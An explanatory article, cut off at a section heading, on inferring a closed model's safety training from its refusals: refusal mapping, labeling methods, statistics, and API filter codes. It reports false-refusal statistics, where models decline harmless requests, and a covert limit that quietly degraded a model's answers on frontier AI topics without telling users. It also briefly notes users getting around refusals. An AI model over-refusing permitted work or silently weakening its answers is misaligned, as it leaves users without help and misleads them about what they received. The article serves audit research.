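# Inferring a Closed Model's Safety Fine-Tuning from Its Refusals

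## What safety fine-tuning is and what outsiders can see of it

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training in which the developer tries to change how the model handles harmful or sensitive requests. Its most visible result is the refusal, a response that declines, wholly or partly, to do what the user asked. Many of the most widely used models, including OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are closed. Outsiders can send them requests and read the responses, but the developer keeps the training data and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) private. An outsider who wonders why such a model declines one request and answers a very similar one therefore has to collect refusals and infer the training that probably produced them.

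Not every refusal has to do with safety. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) separates refusals in which the model *should not* comply, for example because the request is illegal or invades someone's privacy, from those in which it *cannot*, because it lacks a skill or information. Safety fine-tuning aims at the "should not" kind, but the text of a refusal often doesn't make the reason clear. When four annotators each sorted the same 501 refusals into categories, all four agreed on 27% of them, and on about 10% they chose four or more different categories between them. The researchers attributed part of the disagreement to responses that gave no explicit reason. They had deliberately picked unusual refusals, so ordinary ones are probably easier to sort.

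### How a model learns to refuse

Someone who asks "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" wants to avoid an accident, and a good answer is a short list of warnings. But the question shares vocabulary with requests for help making toxic gas, so a model with clumsy safety training might decline it. Refusing a harmless request is called a false refusal, and every stage of training can cause one.

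In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not yet behave as an assistant. After the cleaning question, it might produce an answer, three more similar questions, or a forum moderator's notice that the site gives no advice on chemicals. Public collections of chatbot conversations also contain refusals (von Recum and colleagues took nearly 4,900 of theirs from one such collection), so a base model may learn to refuse to some extent before safety training.

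Everything after pretraining goes by the name of post-training, and it usually begins with instruction tuning. The developer gathers requests, each with a target response that a person or another model has written, and adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. For a request x and a target response made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

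which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the target, given the request and the tokens before it. To teach the false refusal here, the developer needs only a data set in which the cleaning question stands next to "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The model learns those particular words in that particular order. If the same sentence follows thousands of different requests, it can become a refusal template, a fixed form of words that the model reuses whenever it declines. The cleaning question need not even be in the data. Enough refusals of questions about poison gas may carry over to it, because the two kinds of question look alike.

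In preference training, a human or machine rater compares two responses to the same request and marks the better one. For example, a rater instructed to be careful with chemicals might prefer a refusal to a response that lists dangerous combinations. A common method trains a separate reward model r to predict these choices by minimizing −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where x is the request, a is the preferred response, b is the other response, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. The rater only chooses between responses, so the wording of a refusal comes from whatever model or person supplied them. Other methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

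In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be the reward model just described, a language model given a written policy, or a set of explicit rules. If the grader's policy treats any discussion of toxic fumes as a violation, declining the cleaning question scores highest. Training then moves the model toward declining it, in whatever wording scores well, without anyone having to write a target response.

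Developers mix and repeat these stages. Von Recum and colleagues describe post-training as several iterations of instruction tuning and preference-based training, so a refusal in the finished model may have begun in one round and been strengthened in another.

### What developers publish and what they withhold

Companies are fairly open about the behavior they want and much less open about the examples they use to teach it. Von Recum and colleagues traced this through the main publications from 2021 to 2024. In one early Anthropic method, annotators chose the less harmful response. Anthropic published no taxonomy of unsafe requests, so the annotators' choices defined harm in practice. Google DeepMind published detailed rules for its Sparrow chatbot, in 23 subcategories, but withheld the training data and the annotators' ratings. Anthropic published the principles of its "constitution", which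 an AI system used to judge responses, but only a handful of the judgments. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, had six rules and a few examples. OpenAI researchers came closest to showing how the training works when they described how they combined small yes-or-no checks on a response into a reward. But they used a four-category content policy that they called a simplified example, and OpenAI published neither its production policy nor the data.

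The documents of 2026 are far longer, and most of the added length concerns testing. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is only a few short paragraphs, which explain that reasoning allows the company's models to follow "specific guidelines and model policies we've set". Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports how safely the model handles difficult requests and how often it declines legitimate ones. OpenAI also discloses that it trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and that it built stricter rules for users under 18 into post-training. An investigator with a single account may therefore see only one of several refusal boundaries, the lines between similar requests that a model answers and those it refuses.

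Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that post-training aimed at the values in the company's published constitution and that crowd workers contribute preference choices, safety evaluations and adversarial tests. It also mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model without safeguards. Comparing the finished model with that version would isolate much of what safety training did, but the public cannot query the helpful-only version. Anthropic also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that a chat service places before the user's message, strengthened the handling of harmful requests on claude.ai, so some of what users see there does not come from training.

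The European Union's AI Act has added a little public information by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is useful for the inference because it names the company's own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data (text generated by models). Most of its mentions of safety concern data filtering. It mentions safety as a purpose of training examples only once, as a single word in a list of purposes for which internal and third-party models may have generated examples. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its types of text, and Anthropic adds that some of its synthetic data came from models it has not released.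 Neither company discloses how many safety examples it used, what they were about or what a correct response looked like.

Those two summaries are typical. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades such documents from A+ to F, has found 80 of them and lists 46 more models that it thinks need one but for which it found none. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and the one for Claude Opus 5 a C, and gives both a D+ for usefulness. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, gets an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The first filings under California's own training-data law were similarly general. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in general terms and left out details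 they regard as competitively sensitive.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average had fallen from 58 points to about 40 in a year, with training data among the most opaque subjects. Some of that fall may reflect stricter scoring, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy. The indicators cover permitted and prohibited model behavior, the instructions given to data workers, the purpose of synthetic data, and the stages and objectives of training. None specifically covers refusal examples, so a company could score well and outsiders would still have to guess about them.

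Public data sets cannot fill the gap either. Von Recum and colleagues searched several well-known ones for refusals and found none about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although both OpenAI and Anthropic treat biological weapons as a major risk. Any examples the companies use on that subject are unlikely to resemble public data.

### The inference problem

The investigator chooses a set of requests, sends each to the model, usually several times, and records the responses. From that record the investigator wants to learn five things about the safety training:

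- The sources of the training responses. People may have written the refusals, or the developer may have taken them from an earlier model of its own or from a competitor's. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.
- The topics covered, that is, the kinds of request for which the training material taught refusal, as opposed to those the model declines only because they resemble the others.
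- The form of the examples. A target response may be a bare statement of refusal, an explanation of the danger, or both. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) treats this as a design choice with consequences: it compares models trained on the statement alone, on the rationale alone and on the two together, and tests them on harmful requests and on harmless ones that merely look harmful.
- The objective, or what the training rewarded. Declining a dangerous request and helping with the safe part of it are different goals, although both keep harmful content out of the response.
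- The stage at which the model acquired the behavior, from pretraining through to reinforcement learning.

A model's safety behavior can be written as B = F(T), where T is the whole course of training, F is the process that turns training into a model, and B is the probability of every possible response to every possible request. A researcher with an open model can work forward by choosing T, running the training and measuring B. An outside investigator has only a finite sample from B and tries to infer T. This is an inverse problem, and in general it has no unique solution, because different courses of training can produce the same behavior, or behaviors too similar to distinguish with a sample of practical size.

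Suppose a model declines the cleaning question nine times out of ten. The training data may have contained that question paired with a refusal. It may have contained only refusals about poison gas, which the model generalized too broadly. Or it may have contained no written refusals, and a grader penalized answers on the subject. Asking the same question a thousand more times would give a better estimate of the refusal rate but would hardly help distinguish these explanations, whereas a different request might. If the model also declines to explain why a bathroom needs airing after cleaning, overgeneralization becomes more plausible than a single stray example. If it uses the same sentence for every refusal, that favors training on written refusals, though a grader that kept rewarding one phrase could produce the same uniformity.

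In statistical terms, the investigator estimates how probable the observed responses would be under each candidate training, and combines this with how plausible each candidate was beforehand. Published documents help with the estimate of prior plausibility. For instance, OpenAI's list of synthetic-data sources makes it more likely from the start that phrases in GPT-6 Astra's refusals come from GPT-5.6. The result is a ranking of explanations with some measure of confidence, though sometimes two explanations remain equally likely. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues search models for topics they refuse. They write that a refusal may be the result of deliberate training, but that ruling out unintentional generalization requires access to the training data.

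### Who attempts it, and from what evidence

Independent evaluators want to infer a model's safety training because they can test only a small fraction of the requests it will meet, and what they may assume about the rest depends on what the model learned. A model that repeats one sentence on a narrow set of topics could behave quite differently just outside them, while a model trained on a broad policy might stay consistent. Academic researchers want to compare safety methods across companies that do not describe their methods, and von Recum and colleagues built their refusal classifiers partly to audit closed models in this way. Journalists often want to know whether a refusal was intended. A chatbot that will not discuss a political event may be following its developer's instructions or may be applying a rule about violence too broadly, and a story that alleges censorship is accurate only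 in the first case. The warning from Rager and colleagues matters most here, since refusals alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

Outsiders can draw on four kinds of evidence. The wording of refusals can indicate the form of the target responses and sometimes, through shared phrases, which model wrote them. The topics a model refuses, and how often it refuses each, roughly indicate what the training covered. False refusals show which harmless requests the model treats as harmful, and so which features of a request it may have learned to react to. The opening words of a response are worth studying separately because a model writes one token at a time, so a response that begins with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal.

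## Collecting refusals and labeling them

A refusal map records what a model refuses, how often and in what words, over a planned set of requests. To make one, an investigator chooses the requests, writes several paraphrases of each, adds harmless controls, fixes the settings, sends every request several times, and notes the model version and the date. The investigator then labels each response. All of this is best settled before the first response comes in, because an investigator who has seen the results can easily find a reason to drop the inconvenient ones.

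### Choosing the requests

Requests can come from public benchmarks, from logs of real users or from the investigator's own pen.

Benchmarks make results comparable. XSTest has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. It dates from the early days of research on false refusals, and *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses it. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has 450 unsafe instructions divided evenly among 45 categories, which suits a first survey of topics.

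Developers can read the same benchmarks and train on them. A model trained to answer all 250 harmless XSTest requests would get a perfect score on them but might still refuse other harmless requests that mention a weapon. Deleting exact copies from the training data wouldn't rule this out. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions of the items and related synthetic data can all remain. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data, but they can write new requests of the same kind and compare the refusal rates. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) made a similar comparison and found that guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen text for safety, did much worse on new prompts than on public ones, possibly because their training had included the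 public ones.

A gap on a few items proves little, though. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models may answer a benchmark question correctly and fail on a paraphrase, but that in many other cases they fail on the original and succeed on the paraphrase. Memorization cannot explain the second pattern. If a model refuses new versions much more often than the published ones across many items, training on the benchmark is a good explanation. The benchmark would then no longer be a reliable measurement, but the investigator would have learned something about the training data.

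Logs of real conversations contain requests in users' own words. However, they include few requests about some of the subjects that matter most to safety training, such as weapons of mass destruction, and the requests are not independent. *RAW* (2026) classified what users did after a refusal. In 58% of the non-empty turns, the user retried or rephrased the same request, and in another 20% the user tried to get around the refusal. Ten refusals in a log may therefore come from one person asking for one thing. Keeping only the first request on a subject from each conversation removes most of this dependence.

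Purpose-written requests give the most control. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 requests for help with protein design, in 47 sets of three. Each set keeps the task the same but changes the target, from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen to one under the strictest biosecurity rules. The team checked that requests at the three levels did not differ in length and that no technical term appeared at only one level. If a model answers the first request in a set and refuses the third, the target is therefore the likely reason. The team also fixed the wording before querying any model, which matters because people who write their own test usually have a result in mind and could adjust the wording to get it.

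A set of invented requests has no earlier results to compare against, so researchers mapping refusals should combine it with a public benchmark. They can then check user logs to see whether the invented requests resemble anything people ask.

### Paraphrases and harmless controls

A single wording can be very misleading about how a model treats a topic. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) used nine wordings to ask models to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other local services in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. One wording asked for a list of well-regarded options, and the open model gpt-oss-120b never refused it. Two others asked which provider the model would pick for a family member or would trust most, and it refused those 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. Depending on which of these wordings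 they used, an investigator would have concluded that the model's training covered medical referrals heavily or not at all.

These differences may not be arbitrary. Picking a nursing home for someone's mother is closer to personal advice than listing several, and a developer might well want the model to treat the two requests differently. So the investigator needs to separate paraphrases, which should leave the request unchanged, from deliberate changes to the request. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests paraphrases on a large scale, with about 10,000 harmless prompts grouped into clusters of near-equivalents and screened for similarity of meaning. Researchers can use these clusters to find places where a model answers one wording and refuses a similar one.

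Controls help show which part of a request causes a refusal. For the question "Which cleaning products should I never mix?", one control keeps the form and changes the subject ("Which fabrics should I never wash together?"), and another keeps the subject and drops the hazard ("Which cleaning products work best on limescale?"). A model that refuses the original and answers both controls is probably reacting to the combination of chemicals and mixing. If it refuses the limescale question too, the subject alone may cause the refusal.

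A refusal map also needs requests that any safety-trained model should decline. If a model refuses none of them, it may have little safety training, or the investigator's setup may be faulty. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 such requests and sent each one five times to 19 models. Seven models refused every time, while three each refused only once in 75 attempts. Low refusal rates elsewhere in the test should therefore be interpreted differently for those three. The team did not publish the text of these requests, which is good safety practice and keeps them out of future training data.

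### How far framing moves the refusal rate

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, September 2025) compared the effect of wording with that of other causes. The study gave 16 open models three labeling tasks that they had no good reason to refuse: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. Most prompts asked how a particular kind of person would label the text, using 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The instructions had nine paraphrases. Testing every combination would have taken too many queries, so the team drew ten combinations of persona and paraphrase for each text, which still came to about 127,000 prompts per model.

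The choice of model had the largest effect on false refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the paraphrase. On the offensiveness task, refusal rates ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 87% for Llama2-13B. Averaged over the models, the rate was about 15% for offensiveness and 1% for the task about sentences. Models refused prompts with a Black persona 14.7% of the time on average, compared with 4.2% for an able-bodied persona.

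Some models differed widely from the averages. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17% of the offensiveness prompts with a persona and none without one. Gemma2-9B refused 40% of the offensiveness prompts that left it free to explain its answer, but only 13% across all three response formats. The formats were about equally common, which implies that nearly all of its refusals came from the open-ended one. An investigator who tested Gemma2-9B only with "answer with the label" prompts would have missed them.

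Ibrahim and Zaki's wordings changed the kind of help the user wanted, while Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues mostly changed how the model was supposed to answer. This may explain why the small average effect of paraphrasing seems to conflict with what Ibrahim and Zaki found. The persona study is also a limited guide to closed models. It covered only small and medium-sized open models, the newest Llama and Qwen models in it hardly refused at all, and the team detected refusals by matching opening phrases without checking the labels by hand. Persona and wording may not rank the same way in a closed model in 2026, but the design is worth copying because it estimates the effect of framing separately from that of the topic.

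### Settings, repeats and dates

The system prompt, length limit, available tools and temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, need to stay the same throughout. Weidener and colleagues used one short, neutral system prompt for everything, then tried four alternatives on 36 of their requests. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models in this test and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Tools also affect responses. Ibrahim and Zaki found that, with identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra named a doctor in 67% of responses without web search and in 93% with it.

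A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, even when nothing else changes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each across four temperatures, and had a language model label every response as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18–28% of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of requests. Using three responses raised that to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%.

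Even at temperature 0, which should in theory produce the same response every time, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the requests, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. This variation is useful because it tends to be largest near the refusal boundary. In Larsen's closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, responses were by far the least stable for requests about copyrighted text and the most stable for those about self-harm.

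A closed model can change while its public name stays the same, so every response should be recorded with its date and the most exact version identifier available. Ibrahim and Zaki sent all their main queries to the closed model on a single day, August 21, 2026. Weidener and colleagues measured how well each model separated dangerous requests from harmless ones by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless requests from its rate on the dangerous ones. The difference was 65% smaller for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions, so a result for "Claude Opus" without a version number would be hard to interpret. The record should also include the account and the route of access, because OpenAI, for example, applies stricter rules to some users. Blocks by an external filter, which is not part of the model's weights, should go in a separate column.

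These repeats lead to a refusal rate, and a rate needs an interval. Weidener and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which stays accurate when a rate is close to 0 or 1, as refusal rates often are. For an observed rate p̂ in n trials, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses in 57 of 60 trials. The observed rate is 95%, and the interval runs from about 86% to 98%. The simpler textbook formula would put the upper limit slightly above 100%.

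The calculation assumes 60 independent trials, but if the investigator sent 12 paraphrases five times each, they are not independent, because responses to the same paraphrase tend to agree. All three answers might have come from one wording. A standard adjustment divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per paraphrase and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same paraphrase. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 60 trials carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 76% to 99%. Ibrahim and Zaki handled a similar problem by resampling whole cities instead of single recommendations. Such adjustments don't correct for a narrow choice of paraphrases, since the interval only covers wordings like those the investigator thought of.

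### Deciding what counts as a refusal

A model asked for something dangerous may respond with a general essay about safety or a harmless version of what the user wanted. Researchers disagree about how to label these responses. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) has written rules that count a response as a refusal if it deflects without real content, or if it stays on the topic of a harmful request but leaves out everything usable. A response that only asks for clarification of a harmless but incomplete request counts as ambiguous. Von Recum and colleagues instead treat a response that fails to do the task without explicitly declining it as a model failure, not a refusal. The same responses can therefore give two quite different refusal rates.

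Human annotators also have trouble labeling partial refusals. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted responses into three groups and agreed on 97% of refusals, 79% of compliance and only 49% of partial refusals. A separate label for partial help is still useful, because training that rewards refusing and training that rewards helping with the safe part of a request can look the same when every response is labeled yes or no. Weidener and colleagues use five labels (compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-responsive), and anyone who needs a simple rate can merge them afterward.

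### Phrase matching, classifiers and judges

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three common ways to label refusals at scale: searching responses for set phrases, using a classifier trained on examples of refusals, and prompting a general language model with written instructions for judging responses.

Phrase matching is fast and costs almost nothing, and anyone can repeat it exactly, but its mistakes are often silly. *SLDR* (2026) includes "it's important to" in its list of refusal phrases and counts any response containing it as a refusal. A good answer to the cleaning question, such as "It's important to keep bleach away from ammonia," would therefore count as a refusal. Phrase matching can also miss refusals for equally trivial reasons. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found that its pattern had missed several because the pattern contained a straight apostrophe and the model had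 used a curly one.

The accuracy of phrase matching depends on how uniform a model's refusals are. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), it agreed with human labels on 77.5% of 200 responses from 32 models. When it flagged a refusal it was usually correct, but it missed 41 of the 94 real refusals, mostly because they used indirect language. At those error rates, a model that refused half of all requests would appear to refuse about 30%. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90% of responses to XSTest. Weidener and colleagues used phrase matching only for their 15 should-refuse requests. It agreed with their panel of judges on 97.3% of 150 responses, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase list had missed.

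Trained classifiers usually do better than phrase matching. On the same responses where phrase matching scored 77.5% and 90%, classifiers trained to recognize refusals scored 90% and 96.3%. But the classifier has to be trained to detect refusals specifically. A guard model detects harmful content, and neither an answer to a harmless request nor a refusal of one contains any. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that the guard model Llama Guard 3 usually gave lower false-refusal rates than phrase matching. Earlier, in *SORRY-Bench*, classifiers fine-tuned on that benchmark's human judgments reached more than 80% agreement with people, while two general guard models reached about 40%.

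A language-model judge can follow a detailed rulebook and recognize a refusal in unfamiliar words, but its labels can be inconsistent. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,000 responses. They agreed on 89% of them and disagreed most often over whether a response was a full refusal or partial help. One judge sometimes gave different labels to identical text. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a human labeled 100 responses, chosen mainly because they were hard to judge. When the study's two judges agreed with each other, their label matched the human's on 81 of 89 responses. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labeled the response a refusal and the human labeled it compliance.

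Judges sometimes refuse too. Von Recum and colleagues could not use OpenAI's o1 to classify refusals because it often refused the task. *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends reporting a judge's own refusals separately and comparing judges on the items they all labeled. Otherwise, a judge that skips the difficult cases may look better than it is.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If an investigator knows how often a judge is wrong, simple algebra can correct the refusal rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978. Let p be the rate that the judge reports, q₁ its sensitivity (the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals) and q₀ its specificity (the share of non-refusals that it labels correctly). The judge's refusals consist of real ones that it caught and other responses that it mislabeled, so p = q₁θ + (1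 − q₀)(1 − θ), where θ is the true rate. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity labels 10% of responses as refusals. The corrected refusal rate is 0.07/0.92, or about 7.6%. Of 1,000 responses, about 76 would be real refusals, and the judge would correctly label about 72 of them. It would also mislabel about 28 of the other 924 responses as refusals. More than a quarter of the "refusals" in the map would then be errors, even though the judge labels about 97% of all responses correctly.

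The investigator has to estimate those error rates from human-labeled responses, which adds uncertainty. If the 10% comes from 1,000 responses, and the error rates come from 100 human-labeled refusals and 100 human-labeled non-refusals, the interval that Lee and colleagues propose runs from about 2% to 11%. Nearly all the extra width comes from uncertainty about the specificity. When refusals are rare, as false refusals usually are, it is therefore better to hand-label mostly non-refusals.

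A labeling method's error rates on one model may not hold for another. A phrase list that works on a model with a few fixed refusal templates can miss nearly half the refusals of a model that declines indirectly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify any calibration they share across models. Without a separate check for each model, researchers can mistake a difference in how two models phrase refusals for a difference in how often they refuse.

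### Reading the reason for a refusal

Von Recum and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to label why models refuse, using a taxonomy of 16 categories. The "should not" categories are developer instructions, the law, hazardous information, intellectual property, privacy and content that is not safe for work. The "cannot" categories are a missing channel (a text model cannot draw), a missing skill, a request that makes no sense, and several kinds of missing information. A refusal can belong to more than one category. For example, a text-only model asked for a graphic image both cannot and should not comply.

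The team collected 8,650 refusals from public training data and chatbot conversations. GPT-4o proposed categories for each, and one of eight annotators checked and corrected them. The four people who labeled the smaller set of 501 saw no suggestions, and their agreement was moderate. Each annotator's agreement with the majority was between 0.50 and 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

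The researchers then generated 104,000 artificial examples and trained classifiers on them, using 13 categories after leaving out non-refusals, unclear cases and developer instructions. The best classifier applied logistic regression to numerical representations of the refusals produced by a large text-embedding model. It matched the human majority's category 52.47% of the time and at least one annotator's 78% of the time. Random guessing would match the majority about 8% of the time. Mistral Large, the best of the general language models, reached 52.1% at a far higher cost. Current models would probably do better than these 2024 models, but they still couldn't recover a reason that the text does not contain.

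The stated or implied reason for a refusal is thus much harder to identify than the refusal itself. The 52% and the 90% or more that good refusal detectors reach come from different samples, and choosing among 13 categories is harder than choosing between two, but the gap is still large. Broad categories are easier to apply. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the two coders agreed perfectly on whether a refusal cited inability, cited the model's own rules or ethics, or gave no reason.

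When a refusal includes no reason, the annotator has to guess one from the request. Suppose the response to the cleaning question is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." One annotator might label it "hazardous information" and another "legal compliance," but both would be describing the question. Totals from a few hundred such labels would mostly reflect which requests were in the test, and would reveal almost nothing about the training. A refusal map should therefore record any stated reason verbatim, separately from any reason an annotator infers. Even a stated reason needs caution, because a sentence about privacy may be part of a template that the model learned whole and now attaches to requests that have little to do with privacy.

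## Separating trained refusals from filters, system prompts and deployment changes

A refusal can reveal something about a model's safety fine-tuning only if it comes from the model's weights, and some refusals come from other parts of the product. When someone asks a chat app "Which cleaning products should I never mix?", the provider may check the account and filter the question before it reaches a model. The app then adds a system prompt, and sometimes stored memories or search results, and sends everything to a model, which may not be the one the user picked. A second filter may screen the answer as the model generates it. Each of these steps can lead to a refusal, and the provider can change most of them quickly without training anything.

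### Filters and the codes they return

The best place to look for filters is the application programming interface (API), which software uses to query a model, because it returns data about each response along with the text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal in the Claude API. When a safety classifier stops a response, the API gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. When the input fails a validation check, the API returns an error with the code 400. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, and only this kind is direct evidence about the model's training.

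According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier refusal usually includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the response is empty and the output token count is zero. The response still has status code 200, the code for a successful request, so a script that checks only for errors would miss the refusal.

Other providers use different signals. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the filters developers can adjust are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but Google always blocks some content, such as material that endangers children. Google Cloud's separate interface for Gemini has its own codes, listed in *Safety and content filters*. Microsoft adds its own filters to the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud, as its *Content filtering overview* explains. OpenAI applies further safeguards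 to its models most capable of hacking, which it describes in *Cybersecurity checks*.

| Interface | Sign that a filter stopped the request | Sign that a filter stopped the response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API (Anthropic) | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", no text | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", sometimes partial text |
| Gemini API (Google) | Error 400 with "safety", "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" or "blocklist" | Error 400 with "safety", no text |
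| Gemini on Google Cloud (Google) | A block reason, such as "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" | A finish reason, such as "SAFETY", and no text |
| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | Error 400 with "content_filter" | Finish reason "content_filter"; streamed text breaks off |
| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | Error "cyber_policy" | Finish reason "content_filter", or "cyber_policy" partway through |

A code that names a filter is the most reliable sign an outsider can get, because the provider's own system generates it. But some codes are vague. Anthropic's category can be empty, and its documentation is inconsistent about what that means. The three-way list above reserves the stop reason "refusal" for classifiers, but according to an Anthropic billing guide, the model's own refusals can return it too. It is therefore safest to attribute a "refusal" with a named category to a classifier and to treat one without a category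 as ambiguous. Google Cloud's "OTHER" is also vague. It covers every remaining reason for a block and may mean only that the interface doesn't support the user's language.

Testing software can also rename the signals. Inspect, a tool made by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports Claude's classifier refusals as "content_filter", the term OpenAI and Microsoft use. Anyone comparing companies should therefore keep the original responses as well as the tool's summary. If Azure's filter is down, requests go through unfiltered, so the same request may fail one minute and succeed the next. Microsoft includes an error message in the unfiltered response.

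A missing filter code makes a trained refusal more likely but doesn't prove it. Positive evidence is rarer, but OpenAI's API reference defines a separate field for "the refusal message generated by the model", and text in that field is good evidence that a model wrote the refusal. An empty field is only weak evidence against this, because models can also decline in ordinary text.

### What a filter hides

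When a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, we can't observe how the model would have responded. Let R be the share of requests on a topic that end in any kind of refusal, and f the share that an input filter blocked. The model's own refusal rate is R − f if it would have answered every blocked request, and R if it would have refused them all. In a hypothetical case where R is 40% and f is 25%, the model's own rate could be anywhere from 15% to 40%. Sending more requests would not narrow that range.

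Safety filters often add little uncertainty about how often a model itself fails to comply. In Li and colleagues' test of 16 models, the models themselves failed to comply in 77% of responses, and a safety filter returned API errors in another 2%. The models' own rate was therefore between 77% and 79%, depending on how they would have answered the blocked requests. But an average over many models can hide one model or topic where the filter did most of the blocking.

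Output filters hide less of the model's behavior than input filters do. If a filter cuts off a response after two paragraphs of instructions, the model evidently did not refuse, and the investigator can record that its training did not prevent an answer.

### Signs in a chat app

Chat apps rarely show codes, so an investigator has to rely on weaker signs, such as identical text whatever the request. That text could be a filter's fixed notice or a trained refusal template. Varying the request can help tell them apart, because a trained template will often change by a word or two, or appear in the user's language, while a fixed notice usually will not. Details specific to the request are better evidence. If the response to the cleaning question declines but mentions chlorine gas, a language model almost certainly wrote it, though perhaps not the one the user selected.

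Output that vanishes or stops mid-sentence is a fairly good sign of a filter if a notice replaces it. Without a notice, the response may have reached its length limit. The API can distinguish these cases, since Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for a response that reached the token limit and one that filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). Claude also sometimes returns an empty response with the code for a normal ending, typically after using a tool, and this is not a refusal.

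A long delay is weak evidence of an extra safety check. OpenAI may hold back a response while it runs such checks, and the user receives no text if a check fails, but heavy traffic or long reasoning can cause the same delay. The investigator should record the exact notice, the time zone and any request ID, along with the date, version and route of access. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI asks users to include the first three when they report a mistaken block.

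Some interventions are invisible to the user. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card disclosed that the company made the model less effective on requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. Requests about cybersecurity and biology instead produced a visible notice and a switch to a weaker model. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic estimated the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected, the company apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. The API now has a category for it, "frontier_llm". Before the change, an outsider who had not read the 319-page card would have seen only a poor answer, and could easily have attributed it to the model's training or lack of skill.

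### Routing and account restrictions

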